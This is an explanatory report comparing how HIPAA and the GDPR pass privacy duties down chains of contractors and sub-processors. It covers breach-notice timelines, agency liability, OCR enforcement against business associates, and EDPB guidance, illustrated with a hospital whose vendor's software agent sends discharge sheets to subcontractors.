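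Many commenters on the proposal opposed this extension. Some argued that Congress had not authorised it. Others predicted that hospitals would forbid subcontracting or insist on a contract with every subcontractor, or that direct liability would drive suppliers out of health care. HHS replied that if duties stopped at the first contractor, protection would lapse as soon as that contractor passed the work on, and the contractor might escape liability. When commenters asked how many levels the rule would reach, HHS answered that the duties continue "no matter how far 'down the chain' the information flows".

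HHS estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 business associates would spend a total of $21 million to $42 million, or $84 each, to bring their subcontracts into compliance. That estimate is plausible for a company adding standard clauses to existing contracts, but it is a poor guide to the cost for a company whose software may use a new supplier for every task.

Business associates are not subject to every HIPAA duty. According to Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019), an HHS fact sheet lists ten provisions that the department can enforce against them directly. These include improper use or disclosure, failure to report a breach, failure to limit data to what a task needs, and failure to cooperate with an investigation, according to *HHS releases fact sheet on business associates liability under HIPAA*, a notice from IAPP, an association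 of privacy professionals. Business associates must also comply with the Security Rule and sign contracts with their own subcontractors. The hospital remains responsible for telling patients about a breach.

### What a business associate agreement must contain

The required contract is called a business associate agreement, or BAA. Its contents appear in sections 164.504(e) and 164.314(a) of eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy*. The hospital's BAA with A must:

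- set out how A may and must use the information, with no freedom to do what the hospital itself could not, apart from limited exceptions such as A's own administration;
- forbid any other use or disclosure, unless the law requires it;
- require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule;
- require A to report improper uses, security incidents and breaches to the hospital;
- require A to have its subcontractors agree to the same restrictions;
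- require A to help the hospital meet patients' requests to see or correct their records, or to learn who received them;
- hold A to the Privacy Rule's standards whenever it carries out one of the hospital's own duties under that rule;
- open A's relevant records to HHS;
- require A to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible;
- let the hospital end the contract if A violates a material term.

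The subcontractor clause creates a flow-down duty, which each party must impose by contract on the next. A must obtain the same promises from C, including the promise to bind any subcontractor of C's, and C must then obtain them from D. HHS publishes model wording in its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions*, so drafting an agreement is rarely the main difficulty.

HIPAA does not require a BAA to name A's subcontractors, give the hospital a veto over them, or make A carry insurance or cover the hospital's losses. A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask for all of these terms. Otherwise, A can comply fully with HIPAA and the hospital may still not know that C exists.

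### Who contracts with whom in the hospital's chain

The hospital signs a BAA with A. A signs one with B and another with C, and C signs one with D. The regulation expressly exempts the hospital from obtaining assurances from subcontractors. If A's agent sends the sheet to C with no agreement in place, A has broken the Privacy and Security Rules even if C translates perfectly and nothing leaks. The hospital has still met its own contracting duty if it has a proper BAA with A.

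If the hospital knows of a pattern of activity or practice by A that materially breaches their agreement, it must take reasonable steps to end the violation and, if those fail, terminate the contract where feasible. A has the same duty towards C, and C towards D. The hospital has no contract with C to enforce or terminate, so if it learns that C keeps mishandling records, it would have to press A to deal with C. A's failure to do so could breach its own agreement with the hospital.

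This duty depends on what the hospital actually knows. Other parts of the rules also count what a company would have known through reasonable diligence, but this provision omits that wording, so the hospital does not have to look for violations. A single careless disclosure is also probably not the pattern this duty requires.

### How news of a breach travels back up

Suppose D discovers the leak. Under HIPAA, an improper disclosure counts as a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To judge this, it has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who received them, whether that person actually viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. The notice duty covers only "unsecured" information, so it would not apply to D if the files were encrypted to the standard HHS specifies and the key was safe.

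eCFR's *§ 164.410 Notification by a business associate* requires a business associate to give notice without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. The section refers to notifying "the covered entity", but D may not know which hospital the files came from. The contract rules address this because they apply to agreements between two business associates as well as those between a hospital and its contractor, so D reports to C, C to A, and A to the hospital. The hospital then has another 60 days to tell the patient. If each company takes all the time allowed and learns of the leak only from the one below, the patient may not be told until 240 days after D discovers it.

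| Notice | Time allowed | Latest day after D's discovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| D to C | 60 days | Day 60 |
| C to A | 60 days | Day 120 |
| A to the hospital | 60 days | Day 180 |
| The hospital to the patient | 60 days | Day 240 |

The patient could therefore wait almost eight months for notice while stolen details circulate, and each further contractor in the chain could add two more months. Sixty days is only the outer limit, though. A company that confirmed a leak in a week and then did nothing for seven more weeks would violate the rule against unreasonable delay. A BAA can set a much shorter deadline, but the hospital can negotiate only with A, and must rely on A and C to secure equally short deadlines further down the chain.

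A breach counts as discovered on the first day a company knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of the company's employees and agents counts as its own. If A is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days begin when A learns of the leak, and the deadline for telling the patient moves from day 240 to day 180. If every company were the agent of the one above, the hospital's 60 days would arguably begin the day D discovered the leak.

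When a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS when it notifies the patients. It must also alert the news media if more than 500 of the affected patients live in one state. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. The notice to patients must describe what happened, what information was involved and what the hospital is doing about it. It does not have to name the company that lost the data, so a patient may never learn that C or D was involved.

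### When a company answers for its contractor

Section 160.402(c), in eCFR's *Subpart D—Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, makes a covered entity liable for a penalty when its agent violates HIPAA while acting within the scope of the agency relationship. A business associate is also liable for its agents, including subcontractors. "Agent" here means a person or company that counts as an agent under federal common law, the rules developed by federal judges.

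As in general agency law, the right to control the work matters most. In its commentary on the 2013 rule, HHS focused on whether the hospital has authority to give A "interim instructions", meaning directions issued after the relationship has begun. If the hospital can control A only by renegotiating the contract or suing for breach, A is generally not its agent. If the contract lets the hospital direct how A performs the service, A is generally its agent, even if the hospital never uses that power and the contract calls A an independent contractor. Expertise also matters. A small clinic that hires a specialist to de-identify its records probably could not give the specialist useful instructions, so HHS would be unlikely to treat the specialist as the clinic's agent.

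In the discharge chain, C is probably not A's agent under this test either. The hospital's relationship with A is harder to classify. Hospital staff request every sheet through A's software, but requesting the agreed service doesn't necessarily mean controlling how A provides it. The case for agency would be stronger if staff could tell the software which translator to use or make it redo a sheet their way. HHS wrote its test for human contractors and did not consider a product that takes instructions all day.

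If A is the hospital's agent, the hospital is usually still liable when A disobeys its instructions. HHS gives the example of a contractor that sends a health plan more information than necessary, against the covered entity's clear instructions. The contractor is probably still acting within the scope of its agency, because it is doing the assigned work, though badly. Conduct generally falls outside that scope only when it serves no purpose of the covered entity, as when a contractor sells records for private gain. By that reasoning, the hospital could not avoid a penalty by showing that it told A to use approved translators and A's software did not follow the instruction.

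Before 2013, the hospital was not liable for a business associate acting as its agent if the hospital had a proper contract and neither knew of a pattern of violations nor failed to act on one. HHS removed that exception so that a company could not shed responsibility for a HIPAA duty by delegating it. An awkward side effect is that a hospital that keeps the right to direct A closely is more likely to be liable for A's violations than one that leaves A alone. Close direction may still be worth the risk if it prevents the leak.

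### Penalties, and what the patient can do

HHS sets penalties according to how blameworthy the violator was. The amounts below are the base figures in the regulation, which HHS adjusts each year for inflation.

| State of mind | Base penalty per violation |
|---|---:|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $100 to $50,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,000 to $50,000 |
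| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | At least $50,000 |

The regulation's text sets the base cap for identical violations in a calendar year at $1.5 million in every tier. A continuing violation counts again each day, so the total can rise quickly. HHS also considers how many people the violation affected and whether it caused physical, financial or reputational harm.

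A company owes no penalty for a violation that was not due to wilful neglect if it corrected the violation within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. That would help C if it had no reason to suspect that the sheet came from a hospital. A would find it harder to plead ignorance because it built software that handles medical records. If A knew that its agent could send those records to companies without a BAA and did nothing, HHS might call that reckless indifference, which counts as wilful neglect under the regulation. When several companies are responsible for one violation, HHS penalises each of them under the regulation, so a finding against A does not protect C or D.

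The patient cannot seek compensation by suing under HIPAA, because federal courts have consistently held that it gives individuals no right to sue for violations, as an appeals court did in *Acara v. Banks* (2006). The patient can complain to HHS within 180 days of when they knew, or should have known, of the violation. The complaint must name the organisation it is about, which for most patients will be the hospital. HHS must investigate if a first look at the facts suggests wilful neglect, and otherwise may choose whether to. State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA. For compensation, the patient would have to turn to state law, including negligence and any state privacy statute. HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force.

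### Health tools that HIPAA does not reach

Suppose the patient receives the English sheet and asks a consumer chatbot to translate a photo of it. The chatbot company is working for the patient, not the hospital, so it is not a business associate, although the sheet contains the same diagnosis and doses. HHS made this distinction in 2013 for personal health records, online services in which people keep their own medical information. HIPAA does not cover a company that offers such a record directly to the public, even if a hospital's system sends it data with the patient's written authorisation. If a hospital hires the company to offer the record to its patients, the company is a business associate for those records only.

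C could therefore have HIPAA duties for a sheet that A's agent sends but none for the same sheet when a patient uploads it. Outside HIPAA, the Federal Trade Commission has a breach notification rule for vendors of personal health records and their service providers.

### The proposed changes to the Security Rule

Under the present rules, A can rely on C's written promise to protect the records. A proposal HHS published on 6 January 2025 would require A to obtain written verification, at least once a year, that C had put the Security Rule's technical safeguards in place. An expert would have to analyse C's systems, and someone with authority at C would have to certify that the analysis was done and was accurate. The hospital would need the same verification from A, and C from D, but the hospital would still not have to verify C or D directly.

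The proposal would also require a contractor to tell the party above it within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan for emergencies that damage its systems. Under this rule, the party above D would hear quickly about a cyberattack that shut D down, but not about a data theft that left D's systems running. The proposal would also make encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. Encryption is currently "addressable", which means a company can decide that it would not be reasonable in its circumstances, document why, and adopt an equivalent safeguard if one is reasonable.

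These changes are not close to taking effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. HHS also reclassified the project as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are nonbinding planning estimates. The previous overhaul was also slow, as Congress ordered it in 2009 and HHS finished it in 2013 (Troutman, 2026). Until HHS adopts a new rule, A can satisfy its contracting duty with a signed BAA from C, without having anyone inspect C's systems.

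## What has HIPAA enforcement done about contractors?

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has had direct power over contractors since 2013. From 2008 to October 2026 it announced at least 188 penalties and settlements, at least 14 of them with business associates. None of them is clearly a penalty against a subcontractor, a company in the position of translation service C or host D. When OCR acts against a contractor, it usually faults the company for never properly assessing the risks to its own systems, and rarely for the way records passed from one company to another.

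### How many cases there are

OCR lists its enforcement cases in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*. Most are settlements, in which a company agrees to reforms and usually pays, without admitting that it broke the law. If OCR cannot reach a settlement, it can impose a civil money penalty.

Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026), an analysis by a compliance software company, counts 153 entries on that list through March 2026. But some entries cover several cases, including one for eleven enforcement actions in July 2022, and a few are unrelated to HIPAA. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Fines* lists 182 individual cases through April 2026, but omits two that HHS lists, Gulf Coast Pain Consultants and BST.

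At least four more settlements followed. HHS settled with the health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts in June and with OSF Healthcare System in July. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) reports a settlement with Azul Vision in August, and *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) reports one with Lehigh Valley Health Network in October. All four were with health plans or providers.

Published counts of enforcement actions for single years differ widely. TechTarget's *Data privacy enforcement actions shift focus to business associates* cites the law firm BakerHostetler, which counted 23 actions in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Much of the difference between published counts comes from six cases that OCR counted towards 2024 but announced in January 2025.

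| Basis of the count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| BakerHostetler | 23 | 12 |
| The year to which OCR assigned the case | 22 | 15 |
| The year in which OCR announced the case | 16 | 21 |

Enforcement in 2025 therefore fell if we use OCR's dates but rose if we use announcement dates. BakerHostetler's count of 12 is still three below OCR's, and TechTarget does not explain the difference. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026) counts 16 cases from January to August 2025, but includes only those with a missing or inadequate risk analysis. OCR's list has 19 entries for those months. By August 2026, Fisher thought the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

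These are the business associates that have paid:

| Announced | Business associate | Paid | People affected, where listed | Findings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2016 | Catholic Health Care Services | $650,000 | | Risk analysis, failure to safeguard records |
| 2018 | Filefax | $100,000 | | Improper disclosure |
| 2019 | Medical Informatics Engineering | $100,000 | 3.5 million | Risk analysis, improper disclosure |
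| 2020 | CHSPSC | $2,300,000 | Over 6 million | Risk analysis, monitoring, access controls |
| 2023 | MedEvolve | $350,000 | 230,572 | Risk analysis, improper disclosure, no BAA with a subcontractor |
| 2023 | iHealth Solutions | $75,000 | 267 | Risk analysis, improper disclosure |
| 2023 | Doctors' Management Services | $100,000 | 206,695 | Risk analysis, monitoring, improper disclosure |
| 2025 | Elgon | $80,000 | | Risk analysis |
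| 2025 | VPN Solutions | $90,000 | | Risk analysis |
| 2025 | Health Fitness Corporation | $227,816 | | Risk analysis |
| 2025 | Comstar | $75,000 | 585,621 | Risk analysis |
| 2025 | BST | $175,000 | | Risk analysis |
| 2026 | MMG Fusion | $10,000 | About 15 million | Risk analysis, improper disclosure, no notice to clients |
| 2026 | Consociate | $225,000 | 136,539 | Risk analysis |

BakerHostetler counted seven agreements with business associates from November 2024 through 2025, which doubled the total since 2013. The table also lists the seven earlier cases but only five from that period. The sixth may be Inmediata, which settled in December 2024. It is a clearinghouse and therefore a covered entity, but it also handles data for others. The seventh could be MMG Fusion, which signed its agreement in June 2025, although OCR did not announce it until March 2026.

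### The search for a subcontractor

No title on OCR's list through 18 August 2025 identifies a subcontractor as the company that paid. The reasons listed in The HIPAA Journal's table, which runs to April 2026, don't identify one either. None of the four later settlements was with a contractor. Titles seldom describe a company's place in a chain of contractors, so a subcontractor could be among the 14. Three cases come close to being one in which a subcontractor paid.

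VPN Solutions, a Virginia hosting company, stored data for both covered entities and other business associates, so it was in D's position for some customers. Ransomware hit its server in October 2021. According to its agreement with HHS, VPN Solutions reported the breach on behalf of twelve medical practices, all of them covered entities. OCR's only finding was that the company had not done an adequate risk analysis.

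MedEvolve, an Arkansas company that sells billing and management software to medical practices, left a server open to the internet for four months in 2018, and at least one unauthorised person viewed patients' records. HHS's *MedEvolve, Inc. Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* also records that MedEvolve had no BAA with a subcontractor. This is the only one of the 14 cases with that finding, and it is the nearest precedent for vendor A sending a discharge sheet to C without a contract. OCR penalised MedEvolve. The agreement does not name the subcontractor.

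In the remaining case, a doctor complained about a contractor, and his own practice ended up paying OCR. Steven Porter, a gastroenterologist in Utah, reported in 2013 that Elevation43 was blocking access to his patients' records until he paid it $50,000. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with his practice describes Elevation43 as a business associate of his records company, which would put it two hops from him. JD Supra reports instead that Porter had contracted with Elevation43 himself. OCR found that Porter had never done a risk analysis, and his practice paid $100,000, according to HHS's *Health Care Provider Pays $100,000 Settlement to OCR* (2020). Elevation43 had dissolved in 2017, and OCR's list shows no penalty against it.

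### What the contractors did

BST, a New York accounting firm, held patients' information because it was in a health care client's financial files. The firm found ransomware on part of its network in December 2019, reported the breach in February 2020, and settled with HHS in August 2025. Comstar, which handles billing for ambulance services, settled in May 2025 after a ransomware attack. In both cases, OCR's only finding was an inadequate risk analysis.

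Consociate runs employee health plans for other organisations. An intruder got into its systems through a phishing email in July 2020 and was there for six months before the company found its files encrypted in January 2021. The intruder reached a server with records on about 136,500 people. According to HHS, Consociate reported the breach in November and December 2021, at least nine months after finding the encrypted files. It may have learned only later that patient data were involved. The agreement HHS published has no finding on whether Consociate told its clients in time.

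OCR did find a failure to notify at MMG Fusion, which makes software for dental practices. In December 2020, an intruder took patients' names, contact details, dates of birth and appointment times, and the data ended up on the dark web. OCR learned of the breach from a complaint in January 2023 and found that MMG had never told the affected practices, which therefore could not tell their patients. MMG paid $10,000. In *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*, Armon and Abrams attribute the small sum to the company's apparent financial condition.

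Hospitals and clinics have paid much larger sums for missing contracts. North Memorial Health Care paid $1.55 million in 2016 in a case about a missing BAA, and Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic paid $750,000 the same year. The earlier Phoenix Cardiac Surgery case is closer to the discharge chain because it involved ordinary online services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2012) reported that the practice posted patients' information on a publicly accessible internet calendar and sent more to employees' personal email accounts. OCR alleged, among other failures, that the practice had no business associate contracts with the calendar and email providers, and Phoenix paid $100,000. In 2018 Advanced Care Hospitalists, a Florida physicians' group, paid $500,000 after it shared patients' information, without a BAA, with what HHS called an "unknown vendor."

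In at least 15 cases, the findings include a missing or outdated BAA, and MedEvolve is the only business associate in that group. Only two of the 15, MedEvolve and Providence Medical Institute, are from after 2020. In these cases OCR checked whether a contract existed, which is much easier than checking whether the contractor followed it.

### Penalties against harm

The payments bear little relation to the number of people affected. MMG paid one cent for every 15 people whose data it lost. Comstar paid about 13 cents a person, Consociate paid $1.65, and iHealth Solutions, whose breach affected only 267 people, paid $281. The number of people is a crude measure of harm, since a stolen diagnosis can hurt someone more than a stolen appointment time, but a contractor could not estimate its likely penalty from the number of records it holds. The median payment among the 14 is $100,000, and CHSPSC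 paid half of the $4.6 million total.

Contractors hold many records. Between 1 January and 5 June 2026, organisations sent HHS 283 reports of breaches that each affected 500 or more people, 20.5 million in total. Medcurity found that business associates accounted for only 11% of the reports but two of the four largest breaches. The breach at TriZetto Provider Solutions, which processes medical billing, affected 3.43 million people, and the one at Navia Benefit Solutions, a benefits administrator, affected 2.15 million, together 27% of the total. Medcurity also gives higher figures for "recent incidents", with business associates accounting for 22% of breaches and 33% of people affected.

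Even the higher figure may be too low, because a hospital or clinic can file its own report when its contractor loses the data. Five urology and oncology practices in different states reported hacking breaches on the same day in October 2025, which Medcurity considers consistent with an attack on a shared vendor. BakerHostetler, which advises companies after breaches, traced more than a third of its health care clients' incidents in 2025 to vendors.

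The largest case has no published resolution. Change Healthcare, a claims processor owned by UnitedHealth Group, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024 that exposed data on roughly 190 million people. OCR opened an investigation the following month and said its interest in the hospitals and insurers that used Change was secondary. None of the 21 ransomware settlements HHS had announced by 29 July 2026 was with Change. The wait is not unusual given how long BST's case took. Because Change is also a clearinghouse, even a record penalty would be little evidence of how OCR treats a company that is only a contractor.

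### Why most cases concern one firm

Thirteen of the 14 business associates, all but Filefax, faced a finding about risk analysis, the assessment the Security Rule requires of where electronic health information is vulnerable and how serious the threats are. Only MedEvolve and MMG faced findings about their dealings with another company in the chain.

OCR has chosen to emphasize risk analysis, and its Risk Analysis Initiative had completed 13 investigations by April 2026. A failure to analyze risk is also easier to prove, because OCR needs only one company's files. To show that A had sent C more information than a translator needed, OCR would have to compare A's instructions, C's records and perhaps the hospital's contract. Settlements are also negotiated, so a settlement with no finding about a handover does not show that the handover was lawful.

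A good risk analysis can still expose a problem further down the chain. HHS advises companies to identify how health information "enters, flows through, and leaves" their systems. If A followed that advice, it should discover that its agent was sending discharge sheets to translators without a BAA. But the risk analysis that OCR required of Consociate covers equipment and systems that Consociate controls, administers or owns. A similar order against A would not cover C's systems or D's machines.

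If OCR investigated the leak from D, past cases suggest that it would ask D for its risk analysis and A for its agreement with C. It would have much less precedent for penalising C for choosing an insecure host.

### Other pressure on contractors

Besides paying, most of the companies that settle accept a corrective action plan, under which HHS reviews their security work for a set period. VPN Solutions' plan lasted one year, Consociate's and MedEvolve's two, and MMG's three. Some plans cover handovers even when the penalty did not. VPN Solutions had to give HHS a complete list of the clients affected and prove that it had notified them. MedEvolve had to write a policy on BAAs and train its staff. For a small company, this work may cost more than the payment. But a plan binds only the company that signs it, and OCR cannot impose one alongside a civil money penalty.

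Patients can get money from class actions, but generally not from OCR's penalties. OneTouchPoint, a mailing and printing vendor, agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement over a 2022 ransomware attack that affected more than 2.65 million people (Alder, 2026, *OneTouchPoint Agrees to Multi-Million Dollar Data Breach Settlement*). OCR's list shows no penalty against the company through August 2025. Such suits depend on patients learning which company lost their data.

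State attorneys general have often obtained more than OCR from the same company.

| Company | Paid to OCR | Paid to states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comstar | $75,000 | $515,000 |
| Inmediata | $250,000 | $1,400,000 |
| CHSPSC | $2,300,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Medical Informatics Engineering | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The states can add claims under their own privacy and consumer protection laws, and The HIPAA Journal considers those claims easier to win. BakerHostetler saw several states open investigations after OCR had closed its own. Blackbaud, a fundraising software company whose breach affected 5.5 million people, paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia in 2023. The HIPAA Journal lists no OCR penalty against the company.

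State settlements can also be small. *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026) reports a settlement with New York and other states after criminals accessed files on 4.2 million New Yorkers. The penalty comes to about seven cents per affected New Yorker, before counting anyone in the other states.

The states have also taken action against a subcontractor. American Medical Collection Agency, a debt collector whose breach affected 21 million people, worked for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics through another contractor, Optum360. In 2021 a group of states settled with the debt collector for $21 million, but it had already gone bankrupt, and the states suspended the entire payment.

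## How does the GDPR pass duties down a chain of processors?

If the hospital and its patient were in the European Union, the leak from D would fall under the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under HIPAA, the hospital may never learn that C exists, but the GDPR forbids A to send C the patient's sheet without the hospital's written authorisation. It also lets the patient sue for compensation. The GDPR covers personal data in every industry, so similar rules would apply to a car rental firm's bookings.

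### How the law assigns roles

A controller "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. Processing includes almost any operation on the data, such as collecting, storing or deleting them. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another party that the processor engages to do this. The GDPR gives these roles only to people, companies, public authorities and similar bodies, so A's agent, which is software, has none of them.

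The hospital is the controller because it decided to use patients' records to prepare discharge sheets. A is its processor, and B, C and D are sub-processors.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in its Guidelines 07/2020 which decisions a processor can make. The controller must decide the "essential means", such as which data to use, how long to keep them and who receives them. The processor can decide practical matters, such as which software to run. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) confirms that recipients include other processors. A can therefore choose its own database, but the hospital must decide whether a translation company can have the sheet.

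These roles depend on what each party did, whatever their contract calls them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in case C-683/21 concerned a Lithuanian app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. In March 2020, a person claiming to represent the National Public Health Centre told the company ITSS that the centre had chosen it to build the app. Staff at the centre advised ITSS on the questions the app would ask. The app went live in April with a privacy policy that named both organisations as controllers, and 3,802 people entered details such as their addresses and ID numbers. The centre never signed a contract and later dropped the purchase for lack of funds. Lithuania's privacy regulator fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, while ITSS argued that it was the centre's processor.

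The Court held that an organisation is a controller if it influences the purposes and means of processing for its own ends. The centre had commissioned the app for its own public health work and helped shape the questions. In principle that made it a controller, even though it had not handled any data, acquired the app or authorised its release. It could avoid responsibility for the released app only if it had expressly objected beforehand, and the Court left the Lithuanian court to decide whether it had. The privacy policy was relevant only if the centre had agreed, at least implicitly, to appear in it.

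Two organisations are joint controllers if they decide the purposes and means together, even without a formal agreement. Separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how the processing happens. Joint controllers can bear different degrees of responsibility, and one of them may never see the data. Article 26 requires them to agree who will perform which duties, but a person can exercise GDPR rights against any of them whatever they agree. The hospital and A might become joint controllers if they decided together to keep finished sheets and use them to improve A's product.

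*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (Guild, 2024) describes this as the first time the Court's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data. That reading is generous, because the judgment never mentions AI and nothing in it suggests that the app did more than collect answers and pass them on. But the Court's test does not depend on the technology, so it would also apply to a hospital that commissions an AI agent.

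### What Article 28 requires at each hop

Under Article 28(1), the hospital may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data properly. It can judge this from a processor's expertise, resources, reputation, certificates and audit reports. The EDPB regards this as a continuing duty, so the hospital must check again at suitable intervals after signing the contract.

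Article 28(2) forbids A to engage another processor without the hospital's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general. A specific authorisation names the sub-processor and the work it may do. If the hospital does not answer A's request in time, A must treat that as a refusal. With a general authorisation, the hospital approves an initial list of sub-processors, preferably with criteria for later additions. A must then tell the hospital about any intended change early enough for it to object, and can go ahead if the hospital does not object. Updating a list on A's website without notifying the hospital would not be enough.

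Article 28 does not specify what happens after an objection. The contract might let the hospital block C or end the contract without a penalty. Without such a term, a small hospital may have little choice but to accept C or stop using A's product.

Article 28(3) requires a binding contract that describes the processing, the data and the people they concern. The hospital's contract must require A to:

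- process the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise;
- make sure that everyone who handles the data has a duty of confidentiality;
- take the security measures that the GDPR demands;
- follow the rules on engaging sub-processors;
- help the hospital respond when patients exercise their rights, for example by asking to see their data;
- help the hospital with security, breach notices and risk assessments;
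- delete or return the data at the end, as the hospital prefers;
- give the hospital the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

A must also tell the hospital immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. Article 29 makes the rule about instructions a direct legal duty for A and for anyone with access to the data who works under A's authority or the hospital's. A regulator can therefore act against A for ignoring an instruction even if the hospital does not want to enforce the contract.

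Article 28(4) requires A to impose the same data protection obligations on C by contract, and C to impose them on D. The EDPB takes "same" to mean the same in substance, so each company can use its own wording. If C fails to meet its obligations, A remains fully liable to the hospital. Agency law would probably not make A responsible for C in this way.

Liability for D is less clear because C hired it. Article 28(4) makes the "initial processor" liable, which could mean whichever company hired the one that failed. The EDPB uses the term for the company the controller hired, and on that reading A is liable to the hospital for D as well. A could then try to recover its loss from C under their contract.

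The GDPR also has a faster route for news of a leak than HIPAA, under which the news could take 180 days to reach the hospital. Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and normally gives the controller 72 hours to tell the regulator. A sub-processor is legally a processor too, so on the article's wording D must notify the hospital, even if its contract also requires it to tell C. D should know whom to contact, because Article 30 requires a processor to keep a record that names each controller it works for. An organisation with fewer than 250 employees is exempt only if its processing is occasional, unlikely to put people at risk and free of sensitive data such as health records, so D must keep a record whatever its size.

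### How much the hospital must know about the chain

In July 2024 the Danish privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in a chain or only the first line of sub-processors, and how thoroughly it must check them. The EDPB answered the two questions differently in Opinion 22/2024, adopted that October.

However low the risk, the hospital must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, along with a description of each company's work. A should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

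One objection is that this duty is unworkable in a long chain. If A uses ten sub-processors, each of them uses ten more, and each of those uses another ten, the hospital would need details of 1,110 companies besides A for one product. Real chains overlap because many companies rent space from the same few cloud providers, but the list would still change often, and few hospitals have the staff to study it. The law firm HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* describes the EDPB's expectations of controllers as "relatively high". The EDPB concedes that the articles do not explicitly state this duty.

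The EDPB infers this from the hospital's other duties. A patient can ask who received their data, and the Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the controller must normally name the actual recipients. If the hospital corrects or erases a record, it generally has to tell everyone who received that record. It also has to react quickly to a breach anywhere in the chain, and may need to contact D directly if C is insolvent or has stopped answering. More generally, the EDPB says that patients should have no less protection when the hospital hires processors than when it does the work itself, even if the chain is long and complex.

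These are good reasons to require a list of names, and the list is less of a burden than the example suggests. Each company needs to report only its own suppliers and pass on what they report to it. Most of the information should already exist, since nobody may lawfully add a sub-processor without the controller's authorisation. Inspecting all 1,110 companies would be much more work for the hospital, but the EDPB is more flexible about inspections.

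The hospital must still verify that every company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees, but how closely it must check depends on the risk. For low-risk data, it may be able to rely on what A tells it. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so the hospital should examine the information about C and D more closely and ask further questions if anything looks incomplete or wrong. It may rely on A's research, but it remains responsible for the final decision to use C.

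The EDPB expects the hospital to check a sample of the contracts between processors, and to ask for a particular contract if it doubts a company or that company suffers a breach. The hospital does not have to collect every contract. The EDPB also warns that contract terms alone cannot prove that the safeguards are in place. HIPAA's current rules, by contrast, let a company rely on its contractor's signed promise.

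If C or D is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the hospital must also decide whether the data may go there. A or C would document how the data will be protected abroad, and the hospital would have to assess those documents and be able to show them to the regulator.

The opinion is guidance for regulators, and courts can disagree with it. It also covers only some of the hospital's duties, so a hospital that checked its processors properly could still be responsible if their processing broke another part of the GDPR.

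### When a regulator can fine the hospital for what a processor did

The Lithuanian court also asked whether a controller is automatically liable when its processor breaks the rules. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An infringement meets that standard if the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. The regulator does not have to show that senior managers knew.

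If that condition is met, a regulator can fine a controller for processing that a processor carried out on its behalf. The Court made exceptions for cases where the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. In those cases, the processor counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

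If C sold the discharge sheets to an advertiser, C would be the controller for the sale, and the regulator could not fine the hospital for it. The regulator might also be unable to fine the hospital if the hospital had limited A to a list of approved translators and A's agent chose C from outside the list. A would then have decided who received the data, and could become a controller for that handover. Under HIPAA, by contrast, the hospital would usually be liable even in this second case if A were legally the hospital's agent.

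D's leak is harder to classify. D was storing the sheets for the hospital's purposes, which suggests that the regulator could fine the hospital. But D's contract must have required it to keep them secure, so the hospital could say that D departed from the arrangements. If every breach of contract counted as a departure, controllers would almost never answer for their processors, and the Court's general rule would have little purpose. A court would probably apply the exception only to processing that the hospital had not asked for, and treat poor security as a failure to do the requested work properly.

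The regulator would still need to show fault. That would be easy if the hospital had never asked where C stored its files. The court did not explain whether D's negligence could count as the hospital's own if the hospital had checked the chain carefully.

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines on companies.

| Rules broken | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Duties of controllers and processors, including Articles 26, 28 and 29 and the security rules | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover |
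| Basic principles of data protection, and individuals' rights | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |

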